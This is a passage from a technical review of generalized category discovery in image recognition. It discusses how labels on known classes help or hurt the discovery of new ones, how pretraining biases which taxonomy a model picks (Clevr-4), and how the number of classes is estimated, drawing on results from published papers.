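Even so, the classifiers' apparent lead over clustering in discovering new plant species depended on global matching. Under that matching, the clustering method SelEx scores 30.10 percent on the novel species of Herbarium 19, below all seven classifiers in their original form. With the names fixed, it scores 28.17 percent, above all seven. But it is much worse on the known species, at 45.22 percent, so it is not better overall.

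Wang and colleagues recommend reporting both scores for classifiers, partly because most earlier results exist only under global matching.

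## When labels on known classes help or hurt the discovery of new ones

Labels on known classes affect the new groups only indirectly, by changing the representation in which those groups form. This change can help or hurt discovery. In the 2022 baseline, training on the labels alone hurt discovery of the novel CIFAR-100 classes, while combining the labels with the unsupervised loss helped. A theory from 2023 describes when to expect each outcome.

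### Labels as edges in a graph

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *When and How Does Known Class Help Discover Unknown Ones?*, treat every altered copy of every picture as a node in a graph. The weight of the edge between two nodes $x$ and $x'$ is

$$w_{xx'} = \alpha \sum_{i \in Y_L} \mathbb{E}_{a,a' \sim P_i}\big[T(x \mid a)\,T(x' \mid a')\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P_U}\big[T(x \mid u)\,T(x' \mid u)\big]$$

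Here $T(x \mid u)$ is the probability that a random alteration turns picture $u$ into $x$. The first term joins copies of any two labelled pictures $a$ and $a'$ from the same known class $i$, so labels add edges between all the kingfishers, however different they look. The second term joins two nodes if they could be copies of the same unlabelled picture. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two kinds of edge.

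Training gives each node $k$ numbers, which form one row of a matrix $F$. It chooses these numbers to reproduce the edge weights as closely as possible by minimising $\lVert \dot{A} - FF^\top \rVert^2$, where $\dot{A}$ is the matrix of edge weights, scaled so that well-connected nodes do not dominate. The best solution uses the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $\dot{A}$. An eigenvector assigns one number to every node, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the edges support that pattern. One eigenvector might separate red objects from blue ones, and another might separate cubes from spheres. The representation leaves out any pattern whose eigenvalue is not among the $k$ largest.

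The main theorem limits how badly the representation can miss a novel class. Let $y$ contain a 1 for each unlabelled node of that class and a 0 for every other unlabelled node. Let $U$ hold the unlabelled nodes' entries in the $k$ leading eigenvectors, while $U_{>}$ and $L_{>}$ hold the unlabelled and labelled nodes' entries in all the remaining ones. Then

$$\min_{\mu} \lVert y - U\mu \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert (I - P)\, U_{>}^\top y \rVert^2$$

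The left side is the error that remains when a linear formula predicts class membership from the representation. On the right, $U_{>}^\top y$ is the information about the class that the representation lacks, and the projection $P$ removes the part of it that is a linear combination of the rows of $L_{>}$. If the labelled pictures cover all the missing information, the error is zero.

The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact minimum and that the pool contains only novel classes. It gives an upper bound on the error of the best linear classifier one could fit with the true labels. A low bound therefore guarantees that the classes are separable, but k-means might still divide the pictures differently. A high bound does not prove that the labels on known classes are useless, because the actual error may be lower.

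### A red cylinder, a gray cylinder and a gray cube

Sun and colleagues illustrate the theory with four unlabelled objects: a red cube, a red sphere, a blue cube and a blue sphere. The novel class to discover is "red objects". A fifth, labelled picture shows a cylinder. Suppose the link between two objects is 0.25 if they share a shape, 0.20 if they share a colour and 0 if they share neither. With the cylinder first, followed by the four objects in the order above, the links are

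$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & t & t & 0 & 0 \\ t & 1 & 0.20 & 0.25 & 0 \\ t & 0.20 & 1 & 0 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.25 & 0 & 1 & 0.20 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.25 & 0.20 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The value of $t$ is 0.20 for a red cylinder, which shares its colour with two of the objects, and 0 for a gray one. Without the scaling, the matrix of edge weights is $T^2$, which has the same eigenvectors as $T$. The relevant eigenvalues of $T$ are:

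| Pattern over the four objects | Gray cylinder | Red cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| All on the same side | 1.45 | 1.54 |
| Cubes against spheres | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Red against blue | 0.95 | 1.12 |

Suppose the representation can hold only two patterns. With the gray cylinder, it keeps the patterns in the first two rows and loses colour. The best linear prediction of "red" is then 0.5 for every object, which gives a squared error of 4 × 0.25 = 1. With the red cylinder, the colour pattern becomes stronger than the shape pattern, so the representation keeps colour instead. Both red objects now get the same vector and both blue ones get another, so the error falls to zero. A link of about 0.08 to the red objects would be enough to make colour stronger than shape.

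Labelled data can also do harm. Suppose colour is the stronger link, at 0.25, and shape the weaker, at 0.20. Without labels, the four objects group by colour. Adding a labelled gray cube, which links to the other two cubes, raises the shape pattern from 0.95 to 1.12 by the same arithmetic, above the colour pattern's 1.05. The error for "red objects" goes from 0 to 1, though the change would be an improvement for someone who wanted cubes and spheres.

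The example is limited because it contains only one labelled picture, so the label cannot link that picture to another. An unlabelled red cylinder would have had the same effect, which means the example is about which pictures to add rather than whether to label them.

Sun, Shi and Li (2023), in *A Graph-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Open-World Semi-Supervised Learning*, isolate the effect of labels by adding them to some nodes of an unlabelled graph. Their known class is cubes, in red and blue. One novel class is spheres in the same two colours, and the other is cylinders that have nothing in common with the cubes. Colour links are stronger than shape links, so before labelling, a red sphere is grouped with the red cube. Labelling the cubes links the red one to the blue one. With links of 0.25 for colour and 0.20 for shape, and again without the scaling, this raises the eigenvalue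 for the split between cubes and spheres from 0.90 to 1.18, above the 1.10 for the split by colour. The two spheres are then grouped together although neither has a label, and the grouping of the cylinders does not change.

Under their general theorem, labels improve the clustering of a class if the class's overall connection to the labelled data is stronger than its tendency to cluster by itself. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

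The 2023 experiments on real photographs gave more encouraging results than the gray cube. Sun and colleagues trained a network with their graph-based loss and ran k-means on the novel classes of CIFAR-100. With 50 known and 50 novel classes, accuracy was 51.8 percent when they used only the novel pictures, 53.3 percent when they added the known-class pictures without labels, and 64.0 percent when they also added the labels. With 80 known and 20 novel classes, the three figures were 72.7, 68.9 and 85.9 percent. Nearly all the benefit came from the labels, and adding the known-class pictures without them lowered accuracy in the second case.

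### When the same pictures work better without labels

Li, Otholt and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Knowledge May Hurt Novel Class Discovery Performance*, tested whether labels still help when the known classes are unlike the novel ones. They took 240 ImageNet classes from 30 broader categories, such as fruit and flowers, with eight classes in each. For each of the first 15 categories, they put six classes in a labelled set and the other two in an unlabelled set. They then made a second pair of sets from the other 15 categories in the same way. They counted a labelled and an unlabelled set as highly similar if both came from the same 15 categories, and as dissimilar if they came from different groups of 15. For medium similarity, they mixed the two labelled sets equally.

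They then trained each method twice on the same pictures, once with the labels and once with automatically generated pseudo-labels instead. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the novel classes for UNO, the strongest method they tested.

| Similarity | Set 1, no labels | Set 1, labels | Set 2, no labels | Set 2, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 79.6 | 83.9 | 89.2 | 88.4 |
| Medium | 79.7 | 81.0 | 85.2 | 82.0 |
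| Low | 80.3 | 77.2 | 85.3 | 77.5 |

Labels on dissimilar classes lowered the score by 3.1 points on the first set and 7.8 on the second. Labels on similar classes clearly helped only on the first. The pictures also have an effect apart from their labels. On the second set, unlabelled pictures from similar classes gave 89.2 percent, and those from dissimilar classes gave 85.3 percent.

Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because two other methods, RS and NCL, did worse with labels at every level of similarity on ImageNet. On the first set, RS's accuracy fell from 64.9 to 55.3 percent even when the labelled classes were highly similar to the new ones. The results on CIFAR-100 also depend on the method. With the 50–50 split that Sun and colleagues used, labels lowered UNO's accuracy from 64.1 to 62.2 percent but raised NCL's from 50.9 to 53.4. At 64.1 percent, UNO without labels did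 about as well as the graph-based method did with them. Implementations differ, but the comparison suggests that labels seem more useful than they are partly because they have been compared with weak label-free methods.

Some of the harm occurs before discovery begins. UNO normally pretrains its network on the labelled classes, but pretraining without labels improved accuracy by about 2 points in the low-similarity setting. Li and colleagues also trained on targets that mixed the true labels with pseudo-labels. With dissimilar classes, giving the true labels a weight of 0.25 worked 2 to 3 points better than using either kind alone. With similar classes, accuracy rose steadily with the weight of the true labels. Labels on dissimilar classes are therefore still useful, but the standard method relies on them too heavily.

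Li and colleagues propose a measure called transfer flow to predict whether known-class labels will help or hurt. A classifier trained on the known classes assigns each picture from a novel class a probability for each known class. Transfer flow measures how much these probabilities differ from one novel class to another. If the classifier responds to pears and jackfruits in the same way, the flow between them is zero and its outputs cannot help separate them. On ImageNet, the flow was about 0.7 for similar sets and 0.35 for dissimilar ones.

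This calculation needs the true labels of the new classes, so a practical version uses clusters instead. Li and colleagues computed this version for a network trained with labels and one trained without. UNO's accuracies clearly differed in four of the six settings, and the measure correctly indicated the better option in all four. Six settings are too few to establish that the measure is reliable.

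### Choosing which classes to label

The known classes can also be too similar to the novel ones. Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Data Selection for Category Discovery*, trained SimGCD with labels from different subsets of the known classes, sorted by similarity to the novel classes using the datasets' own hierarchies. They also tried labels on insects, which are unrelated to all four target datasets. The table gives percentage accuracy on the novel classes.

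| Target dataset | All original labels | Similar classes | Medium classes | Dissimilar classes | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 57.7 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 61.4 | 3.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 45.0 | 43.4 | 43.2 | 38.4 | 3.1 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 51.8 | 40.0 | 56.6 | 47.6 | 4.5 |
| Stanford Dogs | 58.2 | 45.6 | 53.1 | 50.2 | 2.1 |

The medium subset was the best of the three on birds, aircraft and dogs, and nearly tied with the similar one on cars. With similar labels, most errors were novel pictures assigned to known classes, while with dissimilar labels most were novel pictures put in the wrong new groups. Nearly all the errors with insect labels were of this second kind. Plain k-means scored 32.1 percent on the novel birds without any labels, so training with insect labels did far worse than leaving the representation unchanged.

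The size of the gain on birds is doubtful. Zhao and colleagues report using the DINOv2 backbone, but the 57.7 percent they give for training with all the original labels is the figure published for the older DINO. SimGCD reaches 68.3 percent on novel birds with DINOv2. If they ran the subsets on DINOv2, the medium third of the labels beat the full set by about 11 points rather than 22. This problem does not affect the comparison between subsets.

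Similar classes helped in Li and colleagues' experiments and hurt in these, probably mainly because the pools differed. Li and colleagues used pools that contained only novel classes, so a method could not assign a novel picture to a known class. In a mixed pool, a method can mistake pictures of a novel species for a known species that closely resembles it. "Similar" also has different meanings in the two studies. A pineapple and a pear are both fruit but are easy to tell apart, whereas two bird species in the similar group may be hard to distinguish.

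Zhao and colleagues use these results to weight the labelled classes automatically. For each class, they compute the cosine similarity $\gamma$ between its average vector and the unlabelled picture farthest from it. The class then gets the weight

$$\omega = 630\,\gamma^4(1-\gamma)^4$$

which is 2.46 at a similarity of 0.5 and only 0.04 at 0.1 or 0.9. In one test they pooled the labels of all four datasets and the insects. Without weighting, SimGCD scored 52.3 percent on novel birds and 49.3 percent on novel aircraft, lower than with each dataset's own labels, even though the pool was three to four times as large. Weighting raised the scores to 56.8 and 56.9 percent. A version that favoured the most similar classes lowered them to 44.5 and 39.5 percent.

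Adding more known classes eventually stops helping, even when the classes are suitable. In controlled experiments on synthetic data, *How many classes do we need to see for novel class discovery?* (2025) found that the gains levelled off after a certain number of known classes.

### Known and novel classes in different directions

Liu and colleagues looked for the effect of labels inside a trained SimGCD representation. They collected the vectors of the training pictures, subtracted the mean and applied a singular value decomposition:

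$$\bar{Z} = U \Sigma V^\top$$

Each row of $\bar{Z}$ is one picture's vector. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the space of these vectors, ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. Liu and colleagues split the vectors into two complementary parts, one along the first $k$ directions and one along the rest, and measured accuracy with each part alone.

On CIFAR-100, keeping only the leading directions raised accuracy on the known classes by 2.9 points and lowered it on the novel classes by 24.7. Keeping only the remaining directions raised accuracy on the novel classes by 4.1 points and had a mild effect on the known ones. On FGVC-Aircraft, discarding the leading directions lowered accuracy on the known classes by 37.4 points, while accuracy on the novel classes stayed the same or improved.

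Liu and colleagues attribute this to the labels. Suppose the known bird species differ mainly in bill shape, while two new heron species differ only in leg colour. Training on labels moves the known species apart, which increases the variation due to bill shape. It also pulls together pictures of the same known species, even when their leg colours differ, which reduces the variation due to leg colour. Bill shape becomes a leading direction of variation and leg colour a minor one, so someone who keeps only the leading directions can no longer separate the two herons.

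Neural collapse is an extreme form of this concentration. *Consistent Supervised-Unsupervised Alignment for Generalized Category Discovery* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that in well-trained classifiers, the vectors of each class shrink towards their mean, and the means of $K$ classes spread out until every pair has the same cosine, $-1/(K-1)$. The means then occupy only $K-1$ dimensions. The 80 known classes of CIFAR-100 would need 79 of the 256 dimensions of Liu and colleagues' vectors, and all variation within a class would disappear.

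The graph theory suggests something similar, since labels promote the patterns they support and can push others out of the first $k$. A demoted pattern is lost in the toy graph but apparently survives in SimGCD as a weak direction, which would explain why novel classes can become easier to separate once the strong directions are gone.

The experiment examines the representation only after training, so it does not establish that labels caused the asymmetry. DINO's vectors may already have varied mostly along directions that suit the known classes. Applying the same split before training would show how much the labels added. Comparing the result with the same number of random directions would also help, because removing any directions loses some information.

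### Does separating the two objectives help?

If labels suppress the differences that distinguish novel classes, a method should do better when it trains recognition and discovery in separate directions. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the supervised contrastive loss only to the leading directions and the unsupervised one only to the rest, recomputing the split every five passes through the data. Another loss uses relations to the known classes to group pictures that look novel.

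They added this to SimGCD, DebGCD and a clustering method called CMS. With the DINO backbone, the average gain on novel classes was 2.2 points on Stanford Cars, 1.9 on CIFAR-100, 1.4 on CUB and less than 1 on the other three datasets. One of those was FGVC-Aircraft, where the gain was only 0.5 even though discarding the leading directions had a large effect on the known classes. A strong asymmetry in the representation evidently does not guarantee that training to account for it will help much.

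The separation does not always help by itself. On CUB, it raised SimGCD's accuracy on novel species from 57.7 to 59.6 percent but lowered CMS's from 64.0 to 63.1 percent. Only the complete method improved CMS's accuracy, to 64.8 percent.

A more direct test varied which loss acts on which directions. The table shows percentage accuracy for SimGCD on CUB.

| Supervised loss | Unsupervised loss | Known species | Novel species |
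|---|---|---|---|
| All directions | All directions | 65.6 | 57.7 |
| Leading | Leading | 74.7 | 58.0 |
| Remaining | Remaining | 74.5 | 60.4 |
| Leading | Remaining | 76.6 | 60.9 |
| Remaining | Leading | 70.2 | 63.2 |

The first row is ordinary SimGCD and the fourth is the proposed method. The reversed assignment in the last row is 2.3 points more accurate than the proposed method on novel species, which is evidence against the minor directions simply being the right place for discovery. Liu and colleagues say the results support the intended division of roles, but this holds for known species and overall accuracy, not for novel species.

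Separating the two losses may matter more than which part each is assigned to. The two rows that separate them average 62.1 percent on novel species, compared with 59.2 percent for the two that put both in the same part. One possible reason is that the reversed assignment lets discovery shape the directions with the most variation, where it has more influence on the final groups, and keeps the labels from dominating those directions. If so, where novel-class information sits after ordinary training would be a poor guide to where discovery should take place during new training. This explanation is speculative and rests on one method and one dataset.

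### Conflict between gradients

Zheng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in Gradient Entanglement*, look for the same conflict in the training steps. The gradient of a loss gives the direction in which a small change to the network's weights would raise that loss fastest, and training moves the other way. Zheng and colleagues compare the gradient $g_L$ of the supervised loss alone with the gradient $g$ of the combined loss:

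$$\mathrm{GDC} = 1 - \frac{\langle g_L, g \rangle}{\lVert g_L \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert}$$

The coefficient is 0 if the unsupervised loss leaves the direction unchanged. A second coefficient measures the overlap between known and novel classes as the share of the novel pictures' squared vector length that lies along the main directions of the known classes.

Over the first 200 training steps of SimGCD, the gradient coefficient was 0.27 on CUB (an angle of about 43 degrees) and 0.09 on both Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft (about 25 degrees). Such an angle does not prove that the losses oppose each other, because an unsupervised gradient perpendicular to the supervised one and equal to it in length would give a coefficient of 0.29 without any opposition.

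The overlap was 0.65 on CUB, 0.81 on Stanford Cars and 0.86 on FGVC-Aircraft. The aircraft result does not necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that novel aircraft remained separable without the leading directions. All the novel aircraft may have large, similar components along the known-class directions but differ from one another along other directions.

Zheng and colleagues change the gradients in two ways. They first train a reference model on the labels alone, then pull each labelled picture's vector towards the one this model gives it. For unlabelled pictures, they remove some of the gradient along known-class directions, and remove more for pictures that fit those directions poorly and so are probably novel. They weight each direction by $r/(r + 0.25)$, where $r$ is the strength of the known-class vectors along it, so a direction with strength 1 counts at 80 percent and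 one with strength 0.01 at 4 percent. This gradual weighting scored 1.2 points higher on novel classes than using only the first 16 directions.

These changes raised accuracy on novel classes by an average of 4.3 points across four methods and five datasets. This method and the one from Liu and colleagues both build on SimGCD and use the same baseline figures. The table gives percentage accuracy on novel classes.

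| Dataset | SimGCD | With Liu and colleagues' split | With Zheng and colleagues' gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | 77.9 | 80.2 | 78.3 |
| CUB | 57.7 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 45.0 | 50.6 | 56.6 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 51.8 | 52.8 | 56.3 |

Changing the gradients worked better on four of the five datasets. All these figures use global matching, so some of the gains could come from pictures that the models still place under known-class names.

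However, the size of the improvements does not correspond to the amount of conflict measured. SelEx, a clustering method, had a gradient coefficient of only 0.0005 on CUB, so its unsupervised loss hardly changed the direction of training. Yet its accuracy on novel species rose from 72.8 to 87.9 percent, a much larger gain than SimGCD's. The reference model alone raised accuracy to 85.9 percent, although Zheng and colleagues designed that model to correct a deviation that SelEx barely had.

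On Stanford Cars, the reference model raised SimGCD's accuracy on novel classes from 45.0 to 55.6 percent, while removing the known-class directions from the unlabelled gradients raised it only to 49.6 percent. This result also complicates the idea that better recognition of known classes comes at the expense of discovering new ones. If it did, the reference model should make novel classes harder to discover, because it ties the representation of labelled pictures more closely to what a network learns from labels alone.

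## Which grouping a model picks, and how fine it is

A representation that favours one set of differences will also favour one way of dividing the pictures. The same pictures can often be divided correctly in several ways, each of which is called a taxonomy. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a supermarket that has labels for spaghetti and penne. A discovery method should then separate macaroni from fusilli, but it could also sort the packets by colour, which is equally valid but doesn't match the labels.

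Most benchmarks record only one taxonomy, so a high score has two possible explanations. The model may have inferred from the labels what kind of difference matters, or its strongest existing grouping may have happened to match that taxonomy.

### Four correct answers for the same pictures

To tell these apart, Vaze and colleagues built Clevr-4 in 2023. It has 8,400 computer-generated scenes with one to ten objects each, and all the objects in a scene have the same shape, texture and colour. Shape, texture, colour and count each have ten possible values, which the program picks randomly and independently, so knowing that a scene contains cones gives no clue to their colour. Because all four groupings have ten classes, a method cannot use the number of groups to guess which one is intended either.

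No single clustering can do well on all four. Suppose a clustering into ten groups has accuracy $a$ on shape and $b$ on colour. The scoring pairs each group with one shape and one colour, so an image can be correct on both only if its shape and its colour are paired with the same group. Ten of the 100 combinations of shape and colour meet this condition, and they make up about 10 percent of the images. Every other image can be correct on at most one of the two, so

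$$a + b \le 1 + \frac{1}{10}$$

A perfect clustering by shape can therefore score only about 10 percent on colour, which is chance level. For the same reason, the average over all four taxonomies cannot exceed about 38 percent, however good the representation is.

Vaze and colleagues ran k-means on the vectors of ten pretrained networks, without labels or further training. The table gives percentage accuracy for five of them.

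| Pretraining method | Pretraining data | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | ImageNet without labels | 16.0 | 86.2 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| MAE | ImageNet without labels | 15.1 | 13.5 | 64.7 | 13.9 |
| Supervised (ConvNeXT) | ImageNet with labels | 13.4 | 83.5 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| CLIP | 400 million images with text | 12.4 | 78.7 | 12.3 | 17.9 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images | 11.6 | 98.1 | 11.6 | 12.8 |

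Nine of the ten networks grouped the scenes mainly by shape, while MAE grouped them by colour. DINO and MAE used the same type of vision transformer and the same ImageNet pictures, so their groupings evidently differed because of the pretraining method, not the architecture or the data.

The likely reason is the difference in training tasks. DINO trains a network to give matching outputs for altered copies of a picture, including copies with changed colours, so the network learns to ignore colour. MAE hides most of a picture and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels, which requires getting the colours right. A separate experiment supports this explanation. When Vaze and colleagues trained the 2022 baseline to discover colours, adding random colour changes to the training copies cut its accuracy from 84.5 to 26.1 percent. Blanking out parts of the scenes lowered accuracy on counts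 from 65.2 to 46.6 percent, presumably because it hid some of the objects.

A model can score low on a taxonomy in the table even when its vectors contain the relevant information. DINOv2's accuracies on shape and colour add up to 109.7 percent, almost the maximum of 110, so its colour score could hardly have been higher once the groups followed shape. Vaze and colleagues also removed the directions along which the vectors varied most and clustered what was left, which raised accuracy on other taxonomies and lowered it on the dominant one. For MAE, removing three directions raised accuracy on shape almost sevenfold. MAE's vectors already contained shape, but k-means groups by the largest differences, which for MAE were in colour.

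In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture more than shape. On Clevr-4, however, no ImageNet-trained network scored above 16 percent on texture. The results may not conflict, because the textures in Clevr-4 are patterns on rendered objects, such as zigzags and chessboards, that have little in common with the fur and feathers in ImageNet.

### What five labelled classes change

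Generalized category discovery gives the model a hint about the taxonomy by labelling some of the images. In the Clevr-4 version, half of the images in five of the ten classes have labels. For the count taxonomy, the five partly labelled classes are scenes with one to five objects, and the model has to discover the groups for six to ten.

Feeding these labels into constrained k-means helped on some taxonomies but did not overcome the model's bias towards certain groupings from pretraining. Training with SimGCD helped much more. The table gives percentage accuracy on all the unlabelled images for three starting points.

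| Starting network | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, no pretraining | 58.1 | 97.8 | 96.7 | 67.6 |
| MAE | 54.1 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 53.0 |
| DINOv2 | 76.5 | 99.9 | 87.4 | 51.3 |

With labels on half the classes, accuracy on colour with DINOv2 rose from 11.6 percent under k-means to 87.4 percent, and accuracy on shape with MAE rose from 13.5 to 99.7 percent. These labels were therefore enough to redirect the grouping almost completely on these two taxonomies, though DINOv2 still did worse on colour than a small network with no pretraining.

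On counts, the small network beat DINOv2 by 16 points. The difference is probably larger on the novel counts. A third of the unlabelled images show known counts, on which the small network was 95.7 percent accurate, compared with 53.9 percent on novel ones. If DINOv2 matched the small network on the known counts, its accuracy on the novel ones would be about 29 percent, not far above the 20 percent expected from random assignment to the five new groups.

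Vaze and colleagues conclude that discovery methods inherit the biases of pretraining and can struggle to overcome them. Their comparison supports this only in part, because they trained every layer of the small network but only the last block of the pretrained ones. DINOv2 might count better if all its layers were trained. Pretraining also helped with texture, where DINOv2 led by 18 points.

The small network could easily represent all four taxonomies, since it averaged 99 percent accuracy when every class had labels, but it lacked good training targets for the novel classes. Vaze and colleagues therefore developed μGCD, which takes pseudo-labels from a slowly changing average of the network's earlier versions, making the labels less erratic. This raised the small network's accuracy on counts from 67.6 to 75.5 percent and on texture from 58.1 to 69.8 percent.

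Training on counts used the labels 1 to 5 only as names, so nothing in the labels indicated that 3 comes between 2 and 4. The learned representations still lined up by number of objects, and the line continued past five into the novel counts. A model can therefore extend a taxonomy in the right direction even when it puts the boundaries between categories in the wrong places.

The 2023 paper's results on real photographs also show that a benchmark may reveal little about the use of labels. The next table gives percentage accuracy on novel classes with the DINOv2 backbone, under global matching.

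| Method | CUB birds | Stanford Cars | FGVC-Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, no labels | 71.1 | 31.8 | 19.9 |
| 2022 baseline | 72.3 | 64.7 | 59.2 |
| SimGCD | 68.3 | 66.6 | 60.9 |

On birds, plain k-means beats SimGCD and comes within about a point of the baseline. The way DINOv2 groups birds happens to resemble species, so a high score on novel birds is poor evidence that a method has learned what a species is from the labels. The labels made a large difference on cars and aircraft, so success there is better evidence that a method can extend a taxonomy.

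### Sorting real photographs by a chosen criterion

Clevr-4 is artificial, and Vaze and colleagues caution that findings on such data do not always transfer. Later work has tested several taxonomies on the same real photographs.

Yang, Yin and colleagues, in *Consistent Prompt Tuning for Generalized Category Discovery*, used animal photographs labelled by both animal and surroundings, such as "on grass". They trained discovery methods using the animal labels, the surroundings labels, and combinations of the two. Their own method, CPT, keeps CLIP fixed apart from a small added module and learns a text description for each class. Part of the description is shared by all classes and is meant to capture the criterion for grouping, as the words "the background scene is" would. The table gives percentage accuracy on the novel classes.

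| Taxonomy | Number of classes | SimGCD, DINO | CPT, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 10 | 97.4 | 98.5 |
| Surroundings | 33 | 31.0 | 38.4 |
| Animal and surroundings | 100 | 37.4 | 55.4 |

The drop from animals to surroundings must be partly due to having 33 classes instead of 10. But the number of classes cannot explain all of it, because both methods did better on the 100 combined classes, which include the animal, than on the 33 that ignore it. The preference for the main object therefore persists in real photographs, even when half of the surroundings have labels.

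The shared part of the description seems to help most with discovering new categories. On CUB, Yang and colleagues compared descriptions of equal length with and without it, and found that including it raised accuracy by 5.9 points on novel species and 2.7 on known ones.

Results are better when the model also has the names of the known classes. *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) sorts photographs of people by action, location or mood. A picture of a child drinking in a bedroom belongs to "drinking" when sorted by action and to "residential area" when sorted by location. The paper's method, OAK, leaves CLIP unchanged but feeds it a few trainable vectors along with the image patches. Each criterion has its own set of vectors, so the user can switch criteria by swapping sets.

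OAK trains these vectors with the two contrastive losses of the 2022 baseline and a third loss based on class names. A language model reads the names of the known classes and proposes names for further ones. The program then clusters the images, pairs the clusters with names and trains the vectors to bring each image closer to the text for its name. Accuracy on novel moods reached 87.4 percent. OAK classified 70 percent of the photographs correctly under all three criteria at once, and the 2022 baseline classified 52 percent. Maps of the influential image regions highlighted hands for actions, faces for moods and backgrounds for locations.

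The class names probably help a good deal. Given the names "drinking" and "reading", a language model can infer that the criterion is action without any photographs, whereas the DINO-based methods have to infer this from the pictures.

A user can also state the criterion in words, without labelled examples. In *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search* (Zhao and Mac Aodha, 2025), the user writes a short request, and a language model turns it into a list of specific concepts, such as "bird wing colour: red". CLIP or another model that handles both images and text scores every picture on every concept, and k-means clusters the pictures by their scores. The program then measures how compact and well separated the clusters are and passes the result back to the language model, which revises the list. These steps repeat until the measure stops improving. Tidy clusters by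 colour would score well on this measure even if the user had asked for mood, so only the wording of the concepts keeps the search tied to the requested criterion.

On photographs of people, the CLIP version reached 80.2 percent for actions, 86.7 for locations and 85.3 for moods. CLIP alone scored between 78 and 81 percent on the same tasks, even though it had the true class names. On Clevr-4, the text-guided method reached 76.4 percent for shape and 75.7 for count, but only 36.0 for colour and 35.3 for texture. CLIP with the true names did about as badly on colour and texture, so the low scores are probably due to CLIP rather than the search for concepts.

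The Clevr-4 figures are still puzzling, because CLIP counted up to ten objects much more reliably than it named their colour. Zhao and Mac Aodha also report 34.0 percent on colour for SimGCD, which reached at least 87 percent from all three starting points in the 2023 experiments. The two sets of results are clearly not comparable, and the evidence from photographs is the safer guide to what written instructions can do.

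### Estimating the number of classes

Someone with an unsorted collection has to estimate the number of classes, and the usual procedure comes from Vaze and colleagues' 2022 paper on generalized category discovery. It uses the labelled classes as a test of whether a given number of groups is reasonable:

1. Compute vectors for all images, labelled and unlabelled, with the pretrained backbone.
2. Choose a total number of groups, $k$, and run k-means on all the vectors.
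3. Pair groups with known classes by the Hungarian algorithm and compute accuracy on the labelled images only. Labelled images in unpaired groups count as errors.
4. Repeat with other values of $k$ between the number of known classes and 1,000, using a search method that avoids trying every value, and keep the $k$ with the highest accuracy.

For example, a dataset might contain 50 labelled kingfishers, 50 labelled herons and an unlabelled pool that also includes gulls. With two groups, k-means might put kingfishers and herons together and the gulls apart, so only 50 of the 100 labelled pictures are grouped correctly. With three groups, all 100 are correct. With four, it might split the herons into groups of 30 and 20, leaving 80 correct. The procedure therefore picks three groups, which matches the number of species.

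The score can also fail on the same birds, because it registers mistakes only when they affect labelled classes. If k-means with two groups merges the gulls with the herons, all 100 labelled pictures are still correct and the gulls go unnoticed. The labelled pictures are also all correct if k-means uses a fourth group to split the gulls. Bian, Wang and colleagues make the same objection in *Label-Agnostic Category Discovery* about novel classes that merge into labelled ones.

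The table compares Vaze and colleagues' estimates with the true class counts. Since the number of known classes is certain, all of the error comes from estimating the number of novel ones.

| Dataset | All classes, true | All classes, estimated | Novel classes, true | Novel classes, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 109 | 50 | 59 |
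| CUB | 200 | 231 | 100 | 131 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 230 | 98 | 132 |
| Herbarium 19 | 683 | 520 | 342 | 179 |

An error of 16 percent in the total for CUB becomes an error of 31 percent in the number of new species. For Herbarium 19, the procedure misses almost half of the new species. Small species may be part of the reason, because merging a known species that has only five labelled specimens with a neighbour barely lowers the score. The estimates are also worst where k-means works badly. On Herbarium 19 and Stanford Cars, it puts only about 13 percent of the unlabelled images in the right group, which makes the score a weak signal to optimise.

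The estimated number of categories also depends on the backbone. In 2026, Wang and colleagues, who proposed semantics-preserving evaluation, repeated the procedure with both DINO and CLIP. The CLIP estimate was much more accurate for birds and slightly less accurate for cars. For the 100 novel species in CUB, they obtained 131 with DINO and 112 with CLIP. For the 98 novel types in Stanford Cars, they obtained 132 with DINO and 136 with CLIP.

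Giving SimGCD too many outputs did little harm, as in Wen and colleagues' tests. The table below shows accuracy on novel classes with the known names fixed.

| Dataset and backbone | True number of classes | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, DINO | 58.39 | 60.56 |
| CUB, CLIP | 64.40 | 67.23 |
| Stanford Cars, DINO | 42.70 | 42.60 |
| Stanford Cars, CLIP | 59.38 | 65.39 |

In three of the four cases, accuracy on novel classes was higher with the overestimate, while accuracy on known classes fell by one or two points in three cases. The surplus outputs may absorb pictures that would otherwise be mixed into a good group. The 2022 baseline, whose constrained k-means has to use every group, lost about 4 points of overall accuracy on both datasets when it used the estimates. Even for SimGCD, a good score does not make the estimate useful as a count, since an ornithologist who wants to know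 how many unnamed species are in the collection would get 131 when there are 100.

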